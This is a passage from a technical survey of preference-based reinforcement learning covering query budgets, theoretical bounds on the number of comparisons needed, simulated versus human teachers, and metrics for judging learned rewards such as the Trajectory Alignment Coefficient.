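The remaining human work is mostly fixed. Someone has to describe the task, decide how to show the segments, and check a sample of the answers. If this takes two hours for 1,000 model queries, it also takes two hours for 100,000. A useful report would list this time, the number and price of the model calls, and the number of human checks separately, because a combined count of human and model answers would not measure effort or money.

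Cheap answers may also be less reliable. If a model answers correctly with probability p and its errors are random, an answer carries at most

$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. This is 0.53 bits at an accuracy of 90% and 0.19 at 75%. At 75%, the program therefore needs at least five answers for the information in a single error-free one, which may still be a bargain if each costs a hundredth as much.

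But this calculation assumes the errors are independent. A model that can't distinguish a robot gripping a cup from one just touching it will make the same mistake in thousands of pairs, and asking again won't help. More of its answers will make the reward network more confident in the wrong reward. A few hundred human answers about grip could improve the reward more than any number of additional model calls.

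An evaluator needs some answers from people or from the true reward to measure the model's accuracy. With 100 human checks and an observed agreement of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the true agreement could plausibly be between 72% and 88%. Those checks take about seven minutes at four seconds each. They should focus on behaviour the agent produces late in training, because high agreement on early clips, where one robot walks and the other falls over, is little evidence that the model can distinguish a good walk from a slightly better one.

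## What theory says about how many queries are needed

Experiments show how a method performed on particular tasks with particular budgets. Theorists instead try to prove how many answers are enough on every task that meets certain assumptions. They call this number the *query complexity*. Let $V^{\pi}$ be the expected true return of a policy π, V* the best achievable value, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the method finally produces. The query complexity is the smallest number of comparisons that guarantees

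$$P\big(V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The user chooses an acceptable shortfall ε and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it. If returns range from 0 to 100, ε = 5 and δ = 0.05 mean that the final policy's return is within 5 of the best policy's with at least 95% probability.

*Cumulative regret* adds up the shortfalls during training. In each of T rounds, the agent runs two policies, $\pi_t$ and $\pi'_t$, and the teacher may compare the resulting trajectories:

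$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(2V^* - V^{\pi_t} - V^{\pi'_t}\big)$$

Suppose a method tries two policies in each of 1,000 rounds, all of which earn 10 less than the optimal policy, and then produces an optimal one. Its cumulative regret is 20,000, but its final shortfall is zero. Only the final shortfall matters in a simulator, whereas a robot that serves customers while it learns should also keep its cumulative regret low.

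The number of environment episodes is a separate measure from the number of queries. Each round takes two episodes, whether or not the teacher compares them, and a method may run many more to learn how the environment works.

### What one answer can reveal

Suppose the true reward is one of 1,000 candidates and the teacher never makes an error. Each query splits the remaining candidates into two groups, and the answer rules out one group. Nine answers can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 candidates and ten can distinguish 1,024, so the program needs at least ten in the worst case, and ten are enough only if it can find queries that split the candidates roughly in half. An agent may need fewer answers, because it can learn a good policy without identifying the exact reward. If every candidate has one of the same eight policies as its optimum, three answers could be enough.

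Three feature weights with ten possible values each give 1,000 candidates. Twenty such weights give 10²⁰ candidates and raise the minimum to 67 answers. If the answers contain no errors, the minimum grows in proportion to the number of features, and making each weight ten times as precise adds about 3.3 answers per weight.

Precision costs much more when the teacher makes errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 between two partial returns gives a probability p of 0.55 that the teacher prefers the better segment. If the program repeats the query and takes the majority answer, the number of independent answers it needs to be right with 95% probability is about

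$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2 \, p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2} \approx 270$$

For small gaps, p − 0.5 is about a quarter of the gap, so n is about 10.8 divided by the square of the gap. A gap of 0.1 takes about 1,080 answers, while three are enough for a gap of 2. An answer that is right 55% of the time carries at most 0.007 bits, so even an ideal method needs about 140 of them to gain one bit. A good learner also uses answers about other segments with the same features, so it doesn't repeat the same query hundreds of times. But the main bounds for linear rewards still include the inverse square of the accuracy.

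When the gap between two segments is large, a few answers are enough to tell which is better, but estimating how much better takes many more. The teacher picks the better segment 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.995% of the time at a gap of 10. To estimate the gap to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, the program needs about 60 answers if the gap is near 0, 2,300 if it is near 5, and 340,000 if it is near 10. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the slope of the logistic curve, which is almost flat at large gaps.

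The size of the gaps can determine which policy is best, as in the gamble between a win and a loss. Theorems therefore include a constant κ, equal to 1 divided by the smallest slope the curve can have. If the largest possible gap is G,

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{G} + e^{-G}$$

κ is 5.1 if the total rewards of two segments differ by at most 1, but it rises to 150 if they can differ by 5 and to about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. On the Control Suite walker, two 50-step segments can differ by up to 50, which makes κ about 5 × 10²¹. Dividing all rewards by 50 would reduce κ to 5.1, but the modelled teacher would then be much less reliable and would pick the worse segment at least 27% of the time.

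### Trading queries against regret

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, study how much regret an agent must incur if it asks fewer questions. They assume a *linear MDP*, an environment where the reward and the next-state probabilities are linear functions of d known features.

In each round, Wu and Sun's algorithm estimates the reward from the answers so far and adds random noise, mostly in directions where it has little information, so that the agent explores. Each query compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous round's policy. Wu and Sun prefer this to drawing both trajectories from the same policy, because the two would become too similar as the policy became less random.

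The algorithm doesn't query every pair. It considers random reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, and asks the teacher only if two of them disagree about the difference in return by more than a threshold η on average. Let H be the number of steps per episode, B a limit on the size of the reward weights, and g = √(κ + B²). Apart from constants and logarithms, Wu and Sun prove with high probability that

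$$\text{Regret}_T \lesssim \eta T \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{T}\, d^3 H^{5/2} g + d^{17/2} H^{11/2} g^3 \qquad\qquad \text{Queries}_T \lesssim \frac{d^4 g^4}{\eta^2}$$

A higher threshold saves queries but allows more regret. If η = T^(−β), with β between 0 and ½, regret grows like T^(1−β) and the number of queries like T^(2β). For 10,000 rounds, leaving out all other factors, this gives:

| β | Queries | Cumulative regret | Average regret per round |
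|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| ¼ | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| ½ | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

Each tenfold reduction in average regret takes 100 times as many queries, the same square law as for repeated answers.

No algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved for contextual dueling bandits, a special case in which an episode is a single choice. For any algorithm whose expected regret grows no faster than T^(1−β), there is a problem on which its expected number of queries grows at least as fast as T^(2β). Any algorithm also faces some problem on which its regret grows at least as fast as √T, however many queries it makes.

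The lower bound settles only the dependence on T. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the query bound's dependence on d and H may be loose. With ten features, the factor d⁴ alone multiplies that bound by 10,000.

Wu and Sun also prove a result for nonlinear rewards, with regret averaged over a known prior distribution of rewards and environments. In this result, the *eluder dimension* replaces the number of features. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the function's value at each input can still surprise a learner who knows its approximate values at the earlier ones. The trade-off between T^(1−β) and T^(2β) stays the same if the eluder dimension remains small. Their examples of functions with a small eluder dimension include linear functions and some kernel models, but not deep neural networks.

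### Exploring before asking

The teacher has to stay available throughout training if each answer affects what the agent does next. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) introduces REGIME, an algorithm that avoids this requirement by finishing exploration before the teacher answers any questions.

REGIME first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, without using any reward. It uses the model to find pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered. It then runs each pair once and sends all the trajectories to the teacher together. Several people can answer in parallel, and the developer can reuse the trajectories to learn other rewards based on the same features.

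Zhan and colleagues assume a linear reward, a teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry model, and an environment that a program can learn accurately without rewards. If R limits the size of the features, a sufficient number of answers is of the order

$$\frac{\kappa^2 B^2 R^4 H^5 d^2 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Doubling the number of features or halving the acceptable shortfall quadruples this number. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 32, before counting any increase in κ. Reducing the risk of failure from 5% to 0.5% less than doubles it.

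The number of states affects how many trajectories REGIME needs but not how many answers. In an environment with S states and A actions, and leaving out B, R and H, Zhan and colleagues compare their bounds with those for an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues:

| Algorithm | Trajectory pairs | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε² |
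| REGIME | (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε² | κ²d² / ε² |

With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 features, S²Ad is 400,000. If κ is 5.1, κ²d² is about 2,600, and REGIME's bound on answers is about 155 times lower. If κ is 150, κ²d² is 2.3 million, and REGIME's bound is only 15% lower. Both are upper bounds, so neither comparison proves that the older algorithm needs more answers.

Because κ can be so large, Zhan and colleagues also consider a teacher who compares two actions in the same state by their optimal advantage. κ then depends on the largest advantage instead of the largest return. In the corridor, a step in the wrong direction lowers the return by 2, so κ is about 9.5 however long the corridor is. When the teacher instead compares whole trajectories whose returns differ by up to 10, κ is about 22,000. The drawback, as with the regret model of preferences, is that the teacher has to know a lot about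 optimal behaviour. The optimal advantage must also be linear in known features.

### Choosing informative comparisons

REGIME has to search over all pairs of policies, which no known efficient algorithm can do in general. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) avoids this search by exploring at random. In the version designed only to produce a good final policy, the algorithm draws random reward weights, with more variation in directions that the teacher's answers haven't covered, and trains a policy on them. The teacher compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. At the end, the algorithm averages the weights it estimated along the way and trains the final policy on the average.

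Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume that the reward is linear and that the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model. To allow any kind of environment, they also assume access to a reinforcement learning algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward it is given. The number of answers needed is then of the order κd³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The horizon enters this expression only through κ.

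They compare this with the number of trajectories that REGIME collects, but REGIME's bound on answers, κ²d²/ε², is the fairer comparison. The new bound is lower only if d is smaller than κ. With ten features and an acceptable shortfall of 0.1, the new bound is about 510,000 answers when κ is 5.1, compared with 260,000 for REGIME. When κ is 150, it is 15 million, compared with 226 million. These numbers again leave out constants, logarithms and the sizes of the features and weights.

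A second version of the algorithm aims for low cumulative regret and saves queries through *experimental design*. For each pair of trajectories, let x be the difference between their feature vectors. The algorithm maintains a matrix

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_k x_k x_k^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ a positive constant. The determinant of V measures how well the queries cover the different directions. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the teacher has compared one pair with a difference of (1, 0). The determinant is 2 × 1 = 2. Another query in the same direction would raise it to 3, but a query with a difference of (0, 1) would raise it to 4, so the algorithm chooses the second.

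The algorithm collects trajectory pairs without querying the teacher until comparing them could increase the determinant by a fixed factor. It then picks the most informative pairs one at a time, and stops once the determinant is as high as it would be if the teacher had compared every pair once. With ten features of size 1, and batches that end when the determinant could double, 10,000 rounds produce at most about 100 batches. The teacher can answer all the queries in a batch in parallel.

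This doesn't improve the worst case, where regret of order √T still requires a number of queries proportional to T. The saving depends on how much the pairs in a batch repeat each other. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm on balancing a pole on a cart, with a simulated teacher and ten runs per method. Their agents performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. The version with experimental design reached the highest return with significantly fewer queries than the others. Those other versions used at most 150 comparisons.

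### Smooth rewards and several teachers

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) replaces the linear reward with a smooth function. It uses a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two state-action pairs are, and assumes that similar pairs have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. The agent gets one answer per round.

They prove that its average regret goes to zero, but the rate depends heavily on smoothness. Let ν measure the smoothness and m the number of dimensions of states and actions combined, and define b = 1 + 2ν/m. Over K rounds, the slower of the two terms in their bound on average regret shrinks like

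$$K^{-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}}$$

If ν equals m, b is 3 and the exponent is −1/6. Halving this term takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many answers, compared with four times for a linear reward. The walker has 24 measurements and 6 action values, so m is 30. With a smoothness of 2.5, the exponent is −1/182, and halving the term would take 2¹⁸² times as many answers. Real learners may do far better, since Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether their bound is the best possible.

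The other results assume that all answers come from one consistent teacher. Shi and colleagues consider M sources, such as different annotators, that all compare the agent's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source may deviate from an ideal teacher, but its preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by no more than ω in total over K episodes. Regret here is the shortfall in the probability that an ideal teacher prefers the agent to the reference policy, so it is not a shortfall in true return. Apart from constants and logarithms, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of

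$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

and a matching lower bound, the larger of the two terms. If ω is zero and K is 10,000, one source gives a regret of about 100 and four sources give about 50. The average per episode is then 1/√(KM), where KM is the total number of answers. Four annotators therefore save environment episodes, but not answers.

Adding more sources doesn't remove errors they share. If the sources deviate by an average of 0.01 per episode over 10,000 episodes, ω is 100, and regret stays at about 100 or more however many sources there are. If they are wrong by 0.05 in every episode, ω is 0.05K, so average regret may not fall to zero even with unlimited answers.

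Ignoring the deviations can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a problem on which a standard method that treats all answers as unbiased has a regret of at least about ω√K. When ω is 10 and K is 10,000, this is 1,000, compared with at most about 110 for their algorithm with a single source. Their algorithm avoids the problem by giving less weight to episodes with high uncertainty, which reduces the influence of biased answers there.

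### From a bound to a budget

The bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues is far from a practical budget, even for a small task. Suppose a task has five features, returns lie between −1 and 1, and the user accepts a shortfall of 0.2. The largest gap between returns is then 2, so κ is 9.5 and κd³/ε² is about 30,000. Wu and Sun give the same number for the human feedback behind InstructGPT, a language model whose reward model was a large neural network, while the reward in this example has only five weights.

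The theorem's guarantee requires far more than 30,000 answers, because the short formula leaves out constants and logarithms. With λ = 1 and 95% confidence, the full formula in the proof requires more than 10 trillion. With 150 answers, the most used in the pole-balancing experiment, the full formula guarantees only that the shortfall is below about 15,000, although no policy here can fall short by more than 2.

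The bound and the experiment are consistent because the bound has to cover the hardest problem that meets the assumptions, and several steps in the proof make it looser still. The experiment also departed from the theorem. Its exploration noise followed a simple rule that did not depend on κ or the number of features, and its training algorithm was not guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy. The formulas are therefore more useful for seeing what increases the number of queries needed, such as extra features or a smaller acceptable shortfall, than for deciding how many queries to collect.

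None of these bounds directly covers PEBBLE or similar methods. Their reward networks learn features during training, so there is no fixed d to put into the formula. Kernel models can describe some very wide neural networks, but a guarantee for a fixed kernel doesn't automatically apply to a network whose features change.

The assumptions about people are also optimistic. The calculation with 270 repeated answers treats errors as independent, but a person who sees the same pair again may remember the earlier answer and repeat it. The Bradley-Terry model keeps the error rate for a given gap constant, but a tired person may make more errors late in a session. Most of the theorems count a comparison of two whole trajectories as one query, however long the trajectories take to watch.

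## Simulated teachers, real people and the missing true reward

The theorems assume that a teacher's errors follow a fixed formula, and most of the experiments so far used a simulated teacher that makes no errors at all. B-Pref adds five imperfect teachers, which Lee and colleagues built by changing one part of the error-free teacher at a time. For two segments of H steps, these teachers start from the probability

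$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} (r^1_t - r^2_t)\right)}$$

Here r is the true reward and β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. A γ below 1 makes the early steps of a segment count less than the late ones; this γ is separate from the agent's discount factor. The error-free teacher has γ = 1 and an infinite β.

| Teacher | What it does differently | Setting |
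|---|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses some answers | 10% of answers |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both segments are poor | Threshold δ |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the partial returns are close | Threshold δ |

The simulated teachers Stoc and Mistake both give wrong answers, but tend to do so on different queries. If two segments differ by 0.3 in partial return, Stoc picks the worse one 43% of the time and Mistake 10% of the time. If they differ by 10, Stoc is wrong about once in 22,000 answers, while Mistake is still wrong 10% of the time.

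The Myopic teacher simulates a person who mainly remembers the end of a segment. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight.

The threshold for Skip and Equal depends on how good the agent currently is. If T is the length of an episode and $\bar R$ the agent's average return,

$$\delta = 0.1 \cdot \frac{H}{T} \cdot \bar R$$

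For a walker that averages 600 out of 1,000, a typical 50-step segment is worth 30, so the threshold is 3. The Equal teacher then calls segments worth 41.2 and 40.9 a tie, while the error-free teacher always picks the first. The Skip teacher refuses to answer only if both segments are worth less than 3.

Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and Preference PPO with these teachers on two robot-arm tasks, a four-legged robot and the walker, with ten runs per setting. PEBBLE did better in most environments, especially on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the teachers that never prefer the worse segment (the error-free teacher, Skip and Equal), but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. Lee and colleagues show the results for Myopic only in graphs and draw no conclusion from them in their discussion.

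On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal produced better agents than the error-free teacher. A tie may help because it pulls two nearly equal partial returns together, whereas a forced choice pushes them apart. A query could still be useful if it ended in a tie. With 2,000 queries on this robot, choosing the most uncertain pairs led to more ties from Equal than other selection methods did, but it also produced higher returns.

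To reduce the effect of wrong answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, so that the reward network was not trained to treat any answer as certain. With 500 answers from Mistake on the walker, the gain was marginal. These labels correspond to 5% of answers being wrong, half the actual rate, so labels that match the actual rate more closely might help more.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the five simulated teachers may not model real people exactly, although their program can combine several weaknesses in one teacher. All five also judge by the benchmark's own reward. A person who wants the walker to do something else could disagree with that reward without having any of these weaknesses.

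### People against the error-free teacher

Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with simulated ones in 2017. On the simulated robots, 700 human answers ranged from half as efficient as error-free simulated answers to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot that did clearly better with human answers. The raters had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright, and this instruction helped more than the similar bonus in the programmed reward.

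On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human feedback was less efficient because raters made errors, disagreed with one another, or worked at an uneven pace, which would have concentrated their answers on a small part of the agent's behaviour.

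Each human curve is a single run, while the curves for simulated labels on the robots are averages of five runs. If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 15% of the average score, the difference between a single run and a five-run average has a standard error of about 16%, so a gap of 30% on one task could easily be due to chance. One of the researchers gave the answers for two of the robots, so those results may not hold for people who know less about the task.

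The walker study by Metcalf and colleagues is a much larger comparison, with ten runs for each task and label type. The agents used PEBBLE with REED, and the simulated teacher made no errors.

In each of the ten feedback rounds, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, a tie or "cannot tell", and the majority decided the label. The researchers discarded the pairs that most people could not judge, at most 27 in any round. For each run, they then drew 100 of the remaining labels at random per round, or 1,000 in total.

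The table gives the normalised returns, averaged over training steps.

| Training steps | Stand, people | Stand, simulated | Walk, people | Walk, simulated | Run, people | Run, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0 to 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

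Agents trained on human and simulated labels performed about equally well until the last round of feedback, at step 190,000. After that, the agents trained on simulated labels performed better. The gap was largest on standing, the easiest task for an agent that trains on the true reward.

The first round gives the fairest comparison of the labels, because people and the simulated teacher judged the same clips. In later rounds, each agent's own behaviour determined which clips were judged. After one round of labels and 20,000 further training steps, agents trained on human labels reached normalised returns of 0.66 for standing, 0.87 for walking and 1.01 for running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for agents trained on simulated labels.

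Ties may explain the early advantage. The clips in this round mostly showed aimless movement, and people called many pairs equal, while the simulated teacher never did. This explanation fits the good results with Equal on B-Pref's four-legged robot.

Metcalf and colleagues also conclude that human and simulated labels don't have to match closely to produce similar agents. In the first round, the labels matched for 71% of pairs on standing, 75% on walking and only 58% on running, where agents trained on the two kinds of labels had the closest returns. But every human tie counts as a mismatch here, and agents that have barely started learning to run will look similar whatever their labels were.

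### Why the crowd fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues think people become less able to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. But agreement between raters rose from a Fleiss' κ of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This complicates their explanation, because they also suggest that the rise means the comparisons became easier.

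Standing is the most puzzling task because raters agreed strongly on most pairs by the eighth round, but over all of training their labels matched the simulated ones less often than on either of the other tasks. Independent errors by 50 people would mostly cancel out in a majority vote. Raters may instead have judged standing by something the reward leaves out, or many of them may have misread the clips in the same way.

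The walking task shows how instructions can cause such a difference. Metcalf and colleagues took their instructions from Christiano and colleagues, who told raters to prefer the robot that moved further. The agent trained on human labels learned a gait in which both feet leave the ground at the same time, which is technically a run.

Using only the pairs on which raters agreed most did not help either. After one round, agents trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement had normalised returns of 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for random pairs. Only running improved, from 1.01 to 1.08. Pairs that everyone judges alike may be so obvious that the reward network learns little from them.

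A single rater's labels are likely to be noisier than these. If each person is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of 50 people is right about 90% of the time. The 2,033 participants gave about 280,000 answers to produce the labels for three tasks, so "1,000 labels" greatly understates the human work.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated teachers are justified for developing and comparing methods, although results near the target behaviour may not hold with human teachers. Their evidence supports using simulated labels to predict roughly how one method will do with human labels. It doesn't show that simulated labels can be used to rank methods correctly, because they trained only one method. If method A beats method B with error-free answers but does worse with human ones, the usual experiment would favour the wrong method.

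### Human error or the wrong yardstick

When training on human answers lowers the true return, either the answers or the reward may be flawed. In the PEBBLE experiments, the reward was flawed because it gave the maximum score to a walker that used only one leg. If the walker trained on human answers to use both legs had scored lower, the benchmark would have counted the teacher's correction as a failure.

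Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, measured such disagreement directly. They trained a small four-rotor drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their hand-written reward credits speed along a circle and penalizes abrupt commands and leaving the circle's plane. One person, who had also designed this reward, watched 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and gave 1,000 usable labels.

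The person's preference matched the reward's ranking on 561 pairs and differed from it on 363. The person called the remaining 76 pairs ties. Excluding ties, the match rate was 60.7% (95% confidence interval about 58% to 64%), compared with 50% for guessing, so the agreement is better than chance but weak.

Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reward. The annotator knew exactly what the task was meant to be, so inexperience can't explain the disagreement. They argue that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, and that these qualities are hard to capture in a formula that scores each moment separately.

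The annotator's judgements are also open to question, because they depended on the camera angle and the clips were very short. Merk and colleagues note that viewers cannot see energy use or how fast the drone is commanded to rotate. The reward penalises abrupt commands, which viewers can notice only through their effect on the flight.

The way the program chose pairs probably lowered the agreement too. It picked many of them because its reward networks ranked the two clips differently. Clips in such pairs tend to be close in quality, so the person's choices might match the reward more often on random pairs.

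The drone's flights don't settle the question, because the agent trained on the human labels flew the loops in simulation and on a real drone, but so did agents trained on the hand-written reward or on simulated labels. The best evidence for human feedback is a vertical figure of eight, which had no hand-written reward. It shows that preferences can specify a new manoeuvre, but there was no score to measure how well the drone flew it.

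The paper's main result also uses the hand-written reward as its measure. With simulated answers, the new method reached 88% of the return of an agent trained on that reward, compared with 55% for Preference PPO. However, the reward's own designer contradicted it in 39% of the untied pairs.

Showing the same pairs to the annotator again would help separate the two explanations. Suppose the reward is the right yardstick and the annotator makes only random errors, with at least an even chance of being right on every pair. If the annotator has a chance q of being right on a pair, two answers to it agree with probability

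$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

This is never more than q when q is between 0.5 and 1. If average accuracy is 60.7%, the second set of answers could therefore match the first on at most about 61% of pairs. If the two sets matched on 90% of pairs, most of the disagreement with the reward would have to be systematic. The second session should come long enough after the first that the annotator doesn't remember the earlier answers.

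An annotator's preferences can be consistent but wrong, for example if the camera hides how far the drone drifts out of its plane. Showing the same flight from several angles would test this. If the annotator still prefers the same clip, the reward probably leaves out something the annotator values.

### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests whether people can learn to choose as the learner's model assumes, instead of changing the model. Participants learned how many points each event in a grid world was worth, then compared routes of a delivery vehicle. The researchers tried to make participants' choices follow either partial return or regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible play.

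In one experiment, participants saw each segment's partial return or regret next to the clips. Between 39 and 43 people in each group passed the checks for attention and understanding. With either display, participants' choices fit the intended model significantly better than the control group's did. Rewards learned from these choices also led to near-optimal driving more often for almost every amount of data. But these displays can't be used in a real project, because they require the true reward.

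Training people is more practical. In another experiment, participants learned to calculate either regret or partial return, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs without seeing the values. Their choices again fitted the intended model significantly better than those of the control group. Training in regret also led to better learned rewards, but training in partial return did not, and the rewards learned after it did comparatively poorly.

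The effect only partly carried over to a new task. When people trained on the delivery task and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards, training in partial return still changed their choices, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out, and participants in the regret group did report more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted partial return.

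The mildest method changes only the wording of the question. It made choices fit better, but the effect was significant only for some models and settings.

Such training could make people's answers easier to predict without making them more truthful. The researchers reply that they try to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could check this in the grid world because they had given everyone the same reward. Outside the laboratory, a person's true reward is unknown. Someone who values a natural-looking gait might learn to judge only the distance covered, and the reward network would then fit those answers very well but not reward a natural gait at all.

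The poor results after people were trained in partial return show that a better fit does not guarantee a better reward. Higher held-out accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward has come closer to what people want. Training would also make people behave more like simulated teachers, so agreement between the two would partly result from the training and be weaker evidence of how untrained people answer.

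### Judging the finished agent

If there is no true reward, the most direct test is to ask people about the finished behaviour. Merk and colleagues did a simple version of this when they trained on human labels. They had the annotator choose which saved version of the agent to put on the real drone, instead of selecting it by score.

When raters compare two methods, they should see episodes from the two agents side by side, in random order and without knowing which method produced which. The evaluator then counts how often each method wins. If method A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and the result is barely distinguishable from chance.

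More raters would make the result more precise only for the agents they watched, so comparing methods still requires several training runs of each.

The raters should also be different people from the teachers. An agent learns to satisfy its teacher, even when the teacher is mistaken. A gripper hovering between the camera and a cup can look as if it is holding the cup, and a teacher who rewarded this during training would probably approve of it again in the test. New raters with a second camera angle are more likely to notice the mistake.

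Like the true return, ratings of behaviour say little about the reward function itself.

### Agreement with a human ranking

To test the reward itself, an evaluator can check whether it ranks behaviour as a person does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) for this. A person ranks a set of trajectories, and the program ranks the same set by return under the reward and discount factor in question. It then goes through all the pairs that the person compared:

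$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient, Kendall's tau-b, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a risky trip with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the risky trip above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked but otherwise rank the options the same way. The two rankings would then agree on five of the six pairs and disagree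 on one, so TAC would be (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. If the person instead considered the risky trip and staying parked equally good, TAC would be 5 / √(5 × 6), or about 0.91.

When there are no ties, TAC is twice the held-out accuracy minus 1. The hand-written reward would have a TAC of 198 / √(924 × 1,000), or 0.21, on the drone labels. TAC has the same weaknesses as accuracy, including that it does not test the reward on behaviour absent from all the ranked trajectories.

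Unlike accuracy on short segments, TAC can be unaffected by potential shaping. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping never changes TAC if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states and continue forever. If the evaluator cuts them off, the return includes a fraction of the final state's potential. With a discount factor of 0.99, that fraction is 13% after 200 steps.

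A person can rank 12 trajectories with about 30 well-chosen comparisons, and the ranking gives an order for all 66 pairs. On the test task, scores from 12 trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different behavior, and got theirs from partly trained agents with different reward functions.

A study tested whether the coefficient (TAC) helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning worked on Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. In each round, they saw two reward functions and picked the one they thought better matched an expert's ranking. They chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time with the reward functions alone, 93% with TAC as well, and 95% with TAC and a chart of the rankings. They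 also rated the work as easier, at 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This study used the task's own performance measure both as the "expert" that ranked trajectories and to judge which reward trained the better agents. The experiment shows that a short, error-free ranking is useful for choosing a reward, but not what happens when a person produces the ranking and makes mistakes. The time savings for participants also exclude the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

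*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) moves from choosing rewards to writing them. People who could see the coefficient wrote rewards that produced agents with significantly higher success rates, and their perceived workload was 30% lower. They still went through 40 revisions. The paper also uses the coefficient as a training goal for reward models. An evaluator would then need new rankings to test those models, because a model trained to agree with one set of rankings will score well on that set.

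### Ranking policies without a true reward

Wang and colleagues argue that comparing pairs of trajectories is too coarse to tell a good reward from a mediocre one. Their *Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient* (PPAC) uses the comparisons to build a series of policies, from bad to good, and checks whether the reward ranks them in that order.

The evaluator starts with pairs of trajectories in which one is preferred and the other rejected. Both must begin in the same state. Wang and colleagues assume that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert policy, which is optimal for the unknown true reward, and that all the rejected ones come from another policy. The calculation then has five steps:

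1. An imitation-learning algorithm called SPOIL uses the preferred trajectories to estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert.
2. A network learns to imitate the rejected trajectories. This is the worst policy in the series.
3. The program improves this policy in small steps towards the expert and saves K policies along the way.
4. It runs every saved policy from each starting state in the data and adds up the rewards given by the reward function under test.
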